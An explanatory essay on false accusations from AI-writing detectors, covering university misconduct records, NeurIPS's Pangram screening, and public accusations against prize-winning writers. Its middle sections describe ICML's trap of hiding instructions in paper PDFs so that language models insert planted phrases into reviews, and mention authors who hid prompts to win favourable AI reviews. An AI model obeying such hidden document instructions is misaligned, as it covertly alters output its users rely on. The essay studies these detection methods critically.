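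Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, draws the opposite conclusion from the same research. He wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Aformeziem also recommends staged submissions and oral defences. Charles Knight, a reader, objected under Aformeziem's post that universities keep using take-home essays because they are cheap, and that none of the proposed replacements works. She accepted his point about cost and agreed that it explains why universities turned to software.

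This argument supports using detectors for screening more strongly than it supports punishing students based on a score. It also assumes that instructors will look for evidence on both sides after a flag, but a third of Washington State's hearing cases suggest that they often don't.

### Why nobody knows how many accusations are false

To count false accusations, a university would have to know which accused students were innocent, and a hearing does not establish that. Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That quarter presumably included both innocent students and students who had cheated without leaving enough proof.

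Many accusations never reach a hearing. An instructor can give a zero or ask for a rewrite without filing a report, and Newby received his zero before anyone filed one. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, and suggests that students may not bother to complain when the penalty is light or educational. It adds that it cannot tell from its data how much AI use goes undetected.

Confessions also distort the count, because an innocent student facing months of uncertainty may well confess and take a three-hour workshop instead, and the university will then record a violation. Lawsuits are an even worse sample, because they come from students who received severe penalties and could afford a lawyer, and the courts mostly rule on procedure.

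The records can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose instructors accuse 100 students, of whom 20 are innocent. Ten of the innocent students accept a warning to avoid a hearing, five lose at a hearing and five win. Fifteen of the 80 guilty students also win because the evidence against them is weak. Although the university records 20 students as cleared, the same as the number who were innocent, 15 of those cleared were guilty and 15 innocent students are recorded as having cheated.

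### What a university would have to record

The number of false accusations that begin with a detector is

innocent texts checked × α × share of false flags that lead to an accusation.

Washington State estimated the product of the first two terms at 1,485 for one semester. If instructors acted on 5% of the false flags, they made about 74 false accusations, and if they acted on half, about 740. A university that wants to replace such guesses would need to record:

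- every check, including those that flagged nothing, with the detector's version, settings and threshold
- whether the detector or something else first raised the suspicion
- every accusation, including those that an instructor settled informally
- the exact words of any admission, and what the student stood to gain by making it
- the reason for each outcome, with "the student showed that the work was their own" kept separate from "not proven".

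Some colleges already publish part of this. Hamilton College, for example, publishes short accounts of the allegation and finding in its integrity cases, including those that involve AI.

Even complete records would not show who was innocent, so the university would also need some work whose authorship it knows. It could ask volunteers to write essays under supervision, mix these with ordinary coursework, and count how many of the volunteers its instructors report. If they reported none of 300, the rate of false reports would probably be below 1%, by the rule of three. The volunteers could then go through the interview and the hearing, which would measure the errors of the whole procedure. Giving detector scores to only half of the instructors would test whether honest students are safer with the detector or without it, which Davis and his critics disagreed about.

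## Conferences, publishers and public accusations

Conferences have one advantage over universities in looking for AI use, because their organisers prepare the file that each reviewer reads and can plant something in it. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method to catch reviewers who had promised not to use a language model, and it could calculate the false positive rate without control texts. The same year, another conference, NeurIPS, ran a commercial detector on submitted papers and had to argue about what the scores meant.

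### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A.

The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling a language model to use both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not normally see the instruction, but in tests most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and submitted its answer as the review would therefore usually include both phrases.

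The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the policy in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected the 497 submissions for which they were the designated reciprocal reviewers. This affected any co-authors too, whether or not they knew how the reviews had been written.

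### Why the reviewer's style does not matter

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Suppose that the organisers draw one phrase from a list of W, and that a reviewer who never sees the hidden instruction writes a review containing m phrases from the list. The draw has nothing to do with the review, so the probability that it picked one of those m phrases is

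m / W.

A reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot may have a higher m than other reviewers. But the organisers can count m by searching the review for every phrase on the list, so they know this reviewer's risk of a false match. With an ordinary detector, the false positive rate for a particular writer is usually unknown.

The probability of at least one false match in the whole conference is at most the sum of these risks:

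(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …) / W.

If the sum is too high, the organisers leave out the reviews or phrases with the most matches. They must do this before they see which phrases were drawn, or the calculation is invalid. A Bonferroni correction would not work, because with thousands of reviews it can require a lower p-value than any match can produce.

One of the paper's tests shows how much the random draw matters. Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 reviews from the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) for 1,000 rare technical terms. The reviews contained an average of 4.6 of these terms, and 99.8% contained at least one, so a test that treated any of the terms as a sign of AI would have flagged almost every review. When the researchers drew one term at random for each review, only about 0.4% of reviews contained it, close to the 4.6 in 1,000 that the formula predicts.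 When they drew from a list of 109,989 invented citations, such as a random surname and year, the share rounded to zero.

The researchers also used 28,028 reviews from 2024 as controls. Chatbots had probably written some of these, but the reviews still worked as controls because nobody had hidden a phrase in those papers, so any match would have been a coincidence. An ordinary detector would have needed controls written by people. When the researchers limited the family-wise error rate, they had no false flags in either year.

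ICML drew two phrases from a list of 170,000, which makes a coincidental match far less likely. The list contains about 14 billion possible pairs. A human review that included six of the phrases would contain 15 of those pairs, so its chance of matching the drawn pair would be about 1 in a billion. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews, if 795 is 1% of them. Even if every review carried that risk, the chance of any false match would be about 0.00008. Agarwal and colleagues calculated 0.0001 for the reviews under Policy A. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 3,000 would produce about 27 false flags in 80,000 human-written reviews.

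If a model follows the instruction 80% of the time, a match is several hundred million times as probable from a pasted AI review as from a human one, so the base rate hardly matters.

### What a match shows, and what reviewers objected to

The 0.0001 figure accounts only for coincidence. A reviewer could notice the hidden text and quote it to complain about it, so a person at ICML read every flagged review to rule this out.

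A genuine match shows that a language model was given the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but not that the opinion came from the model. Under Policy B, for example, a reviewer might have given a chatbot the paper and a finished review to polish, and the two phrases could have appeared in the result. ICML took action only under Policy A, where any use of a model was a breach regardless of who formed the opinion. Agarwal and colleagues say that they make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews.

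A review without the phrases is weak evidence of innocence, because the method was public for almost the whole review period and anyone who knew about it could delete them. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless users.

NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload submissions to chatbots, later hid instructions in the papers it sent them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who considers it corrosive to set a trap that presumes bad faith. Nihar Shah, who co-invented the method and led the ICML effort, replies that he has rarely seen such strong support for anything in peer review. He says people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without putting in any effort.

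Auer's more practical complaint was that the hidden text led him to reject a paper by mistake. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made the text visible. Some authors had been caught hiding their own instructions to get favourable AI reviews, and he assumed that these authors had done the same. He withdrew the rejection after he found hidden text in a second paper. The method has almost no false positives among reviewers, but here it led to a false accusation against authors. NeurIPS says that it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if the reviewers ask.

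The NeurIPS version may also lack ICML's guarantee. Its phrases included "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people might write unprompted. The AI researcher Sara Atito also found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were the same everywhere, they were not drawn at random, and a reviewer who often uses one of them could match it in every review. Outsiders cannot check because the organisers decline to discuss the details, which would make the trap less effective.

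### NeurIPS and the position papers

Organisers cannot catch AI-written papers by planting text in a file, as they can with reviews. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required that people substantially write the papers themselves and use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". The track's chairs checked 969 submissions with the AI detector Pangram. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal and required proof of compliance for another 123 (12.7%).

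Pangram divides a paper into windows, which are 250 to 350 words long by default, and flags each window that scores above 0.75. The paper's overall score is the percentage of windows flagged. The chairs describe the 0.75 threshold as a probability that the window contains AI-generated text, but Pangram's report on version 3.3, the version they used, describes the scale as a degree of AI assistance. In the initial run, 28.2% of submissions had every window flagged.

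The chairs were surprised by this and worried that a little AI text could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change also made the test less sensitive. All ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write from scratch scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones.

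These are the rules they settled on:

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Consequence | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected without review | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Proof of compliance, or rejection | 123 |

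Some papers in the second and third rows would have been rejected on their score anyway. About 123 submissions scored at least 90%, which suggests that around 55 of the 178 were rejected only because of the additional conditions.

### Random error cannot explain 301 flags

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. None scored 50% or higher. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

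Even at a false positive rate of 1.9%, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 18 of the 969 submissions if people had written all of them unaided. The chairs acted on 301, so random errors on human text could account for at most about 6% of the cases. At the rate of under 0.1% that the chairs quote for Pangram, such errors could account for about one paper.

The control is imperfect because the chairs ran it with the long windows but made their decisions with the short ones, and shorter passages give a detector less evidence. But a 5,000-word paper has about 50 short windows, and Pangram would have to be wrong about 40 of them to give an unaided paper a score of 80%. That could happen only if the author's normal style repeatedly triggered false positives. Researchers may also have started to write more like AI since 2022. If that were common, though, newer papers in the same field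 should score high too, and only 1% of 204 FAccT papers from 2025 reached 50%.

An innocent author's best objection is therefore that the score does not measure what the policy prohibited. The 159 old papers cannot be used to test this objection, because they were written before ChatGPT existed and so none were edited with it. If 300 authors stayed within the rules but let a chatbot edit much of their wording, and a fifth of them scored 80% or more, then 60 of the 301 flags would be on authors who had complied.

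The chairs tested this by taking a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and having GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permissible edits such as proofreading, but it flagged those that the model had written or substantially rewritten. However, zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%. In the study of academic abstracts described earlier, Pangram flagged 64% of human abstracts after an AI had polished them, although that polishing went further than copy-editing.

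It is also unclear where copy-editing ends. The chairs class heavy line editing, reorganising an argument and translation as "borderline permissible". A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it may be responsible for every idea in it and still get a score near 100%. The chairs concede that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rules, but they argue that reviewers should not have to do the work of telling them apart.

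That is a good argument for banning papers that read as AI-generated, and under such a ban the Pangram score would have measured the offence almost directly. But the actual policy was about how authors had used AI, and the score is only indirect evidence of that.

### Another rejection, a denial and a missing draft

The additional conditions vary widely in quality. Another rejected paper is evidence, because people who use AI for one text tend to use it for others. But if the other rejection also came from a Pangram score, the chairs were partly counting the same evidence twice. An author who edits every paper in the same permitted way could be flagged for all of them. The condition also applied if *any* author had another rejection, so the chairs could reject a whole team's appeal because of one member's other paper. I think the chairs can justifiably ask for proof when there is such a record,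 but they should then look at the proof.

The declaration rule counted a denial of AI use against the author. Authors who admitted using AI faced rejection without appeal at a score of 90%, but those who said they had used none faced it at 50%. A high score and a denial together suggest a lie, so the lower threshold makes sense for guilty authors, but it also applied to those who truthfully reported using no AI. Any of them who were wrongly rejected could not appeal, though there were probably few, since none of the control papers reached 50%.

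The 123 authors who could respond had to supply a version history with three marked points: the paper before any AI edits, just after the most substantial AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. The policy had asked authors to state how they used AI and to attest that they had followed the rules, but it had not told them to keep such a history. Bassett and colleagues' objection to penalising students for missing drafts applies here too.

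The chairs can reply that a rejected paper can go to another conference, so a mistaken rejection does far less harm than a mistaken expulsion. That justifies a lower standard of proof than a university needs, but a missing draft is no stronger as evidence at a conference than at a university.

The appeal outcomes would not show how many of the 123 were innocent, because authors could withdraw instead of appealing. An author who withdrew may have broken the rule, or may have had no old drafts and preferred to submit elsewhere.

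### Detectors as a reason to look

For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers used detectors only to choose papers for examination by the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. Because detectors can be wrong, the organisers promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims.

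Under this approach, a false flag only leads to a closer reading of an honest author's paper, unless the area chair finds something. The author still faces some risk, because close readings turn up mistakes. If one honest paper in 20 contains a garbled reference that looks invented, an area chair who examines 200 wrongly flagged papers will find about ten such papers, while the same mistakes go unnoticed in papers that nobody flagged. The author can at least answer a specific charge about a reference by producing the source.

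*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) mainly criticizes detectors for not testing whether a reviewer's use of AI broke the rules. Most conferences allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and then ask a chatbot to correct the English. A detector would be more likely to flag that review than one by a reviewer who breached the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a chatbot but wrote every word of the review alone.

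Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want a detection report to compare the hypothesis that the author or reviewer worked in a way the rule permits with the hypothesis that they worked in a way it prohibits. The report should name the rule, the evidence used, the evidence missing, the texts used to calibrate the test, and the conditions under which the result holds. "Not enough evidence" should be a possible conclusion. One of their examples gives a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting and includes a warning that the calibration is weak for reviews of under 300 words. An accused reviewer can dispute each of those statements separately, which isn't possible when a report gives only a score such as "87% AI".

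They also want the venue to set its tolerated rate of false accusations before it sees any cases. The NeurIPS chairs chose their window length after seeing the first scores. Although they chose the more lenient option, another group could have picked whichever length gave the number of rejections it wanted.

A report that gives a probability should also state the base rate it assumes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions where 1% of authors broke the rule. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant authors would flag 160 violators and 198 compliant authors. The best detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of unaided writing, but the rate could be far higher if many compliant authors had permission to polish their text with AI.

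Calibration is the hard part of the proposal, because a conference would need examples of permitted and prohibited work, with drafts and chatbot logs, and collecting those from real authors would be intrusive. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest a series of steps from a request for clarification to a sanction. Each step would require more evidence than the one before, and a detector's report alone would never be enough for a sanction.

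### Editors and the writers they turn down

Journals can also err by failing to act on inadequately disclosed AI use. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) says that within two months he received three papers to review that were largely or substantially AI-generated, with missing or incomplete disclosures. He told the editors, who declined to act and said he could mention it in his review. Munger relies on his own judgment to identify AI writing. He may be right, but a journal that punished authors on a reviewer's impression would be using a test with an unknown false positive rate.

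Book and magazine editors rarely hold anything like a hearing. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit, and that the flags were not the deciding factor. Outsiders cannot tell whether McGraw lost the job because of them.

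McGraw has since stopped using em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to look more human. Counts of accusations do not include this kind of harm from false flags.

Another of NPR's cases is certainly a false positive. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, explains that many detectors measure how predictable a text is, and that text is unusually predictable to a language model that was trained on it. Such detectors put published authors at greater risk than unpublished ones. A detector trained on labelled examples may have the opposite bias if its training data included the same book labelled as human.

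Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions for a time in 2023 after AI-written stories helped double the number he received. He does not screen with detectors, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He would keep any suspicion private: "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Editors turn down most stories anyway, so a mistaken rejection does much less harm than a public charge of fraud. But a writer who never learns the reason cannot correct the mistake, and may be rejected elsewhere for the same reason.

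### Accusations by anyone with a detector

Anyone can make a public accusation without involving an editor, because prizewinning stories are often free to read online and can be pasted into a detector.

Readers and judges for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries in 2026, according to The Free Press (2026). After readers accused one of the winners of using AI, the detection company Pangram scanned the prize's archive of regional winners back to 2012. Pangram's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction* names one of the five winners from 2025 and three of the five from 2026 as showing strong signs of AI. Longreads (2026) recounts that the journalist Vauhini Vara also had a doctoral student who works for Pangram scan the archive for an article in The Atlantic.

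Scanning the whole archive was much better than scanning one story, because the older winners serve as controls. At five a year, there were about 55 winners up to 2022, and Pangram reports flagging none of them. The false positive rate on such stories could still be as high as 5.3%. At that rate, the chance of three or more false flags among five stories would be about 1 in 700. But the first accusation prompted the scan, so that story shouldn't count as one of the scan's results. The chance of at least two false flags among the other four is about 1 in 60. At the far lower rates found in large tests, either result would be practically impossible by chance.

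So coincidence is a poor explanation, but Pangram may have trained on some of the old stories, which would make them unreliable controls. The scan also cannot distinguish a story written by a chatbot from a writer's own draft that a chatbot edited or translated.

Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects that Pangram's only evidence for its headline about prizewinning fiction is its own scores. She also criticises the company for reporting only missed AI texts in some tests and only false positives in others, when a reader needs both. This criticism is fair, because a program that called everything human would make no false accusations but would miss every AI text.

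Bender's suspicion of one perfect result seems less justified. Pangram reported no false positives among 25,996 student essays, and Bender says perfect scores usually point to a faulty test, such as one that includes training data. That could have happened here, because the essays come from a known research collection. But if the true false positive rate were the 1 in 25,000 that Pangram claims, a test of this size would produce no errors about 35% of the time, so the result isn't suspicious in itself.

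An AI detector's score can quickly lead to a public accusation, as happened with the Caine Prize for African Writing. In October 2026, within days of the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza winning the prize for "The Blue Fighter", Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had classed the story as AI-generated. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) adds that the only part not classed this way was an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said that he had written the story himself and based it on his family's life. He responded to the suggestion that it differed from his earlier work by saying that writers change and improve over five years.

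The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that the prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, heard of the allegation on a Friday and that the magazine's article appeared that Sunday. She complained that the magazine had not waited for a human investigation. Vara's defence was that Pangram's internal research showed the detector was rarely wrong. That claim concerns the false positive rate, which alone does not determine how likely it is that a flagged winner used AI.

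In November, about a month after the article appeared, the prize cleared Kundizeza of the AI allegations (allAfrica, 2026). It confirmed him as the winner after an investigation (Whitehead, 2026, *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review*).

Trace & Address' *Defending the Human* (2026) describes how, later that month, a newsletter ran the winning short story and poem from the Canadian broadcaster CBC's prizes through Pangram, one day after the poem's prize was announced, and reported both as 100% AI-generated. Originality.ai, which sells a rival detector, then published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem. The newsletter called its evidence "circumstantial", and Pangram and Originality.ai both say their scores are not proof, but it was the percentages that people shared online.

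Neither detector's general error rate can be assumed to hold for poetry or short fiction. Pangram reported a false positive rate of 3.5% on poetry for an earlier version. If that rate still held and 10% of winning poems were AI-written, about one in four flagged poems would be human work. Originality.ai wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the fiction passages in Epoch AI's test. If it also flagged a short story that Pangram had flagged, the odds that the story was AI-written would therefore rise by a factor of at most about ten, even if the two detectors' errors were independent.

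It is also impossible to know how many other works people scanned before they found one to post about. If somebody runs 500 prizewinning stories through a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 39%. At a rate of 1%, it is over 99%. People who find nothing have nothing to post, so the public sees the flagged stories but not the hundreds that passed. This is the look-elsewhere effect again, with the search spread across many people. During the Commonwealth dispute, people also scanned text by one of the prize's judges, which Pangram rated "AI-assisted", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

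People can also be unfair in choosing whose work to scan. African writers complained that people mainly accuse authors who are not white of using AI, and Bender thinks the detector gives racism an appearance of objectivity. This can happen even if the detector is unbiased. If it wrongly flags 1% of each group's stories, and people scan 900 stories by black authors and 100 by white authors, they should expect nine false accusations against black authors and one against a white author. Testing the detector on both groups would not reveal the bias in whom people choose to scan. That would show only in a list of every story scanned, which the strangers who do the scanning do not keep.
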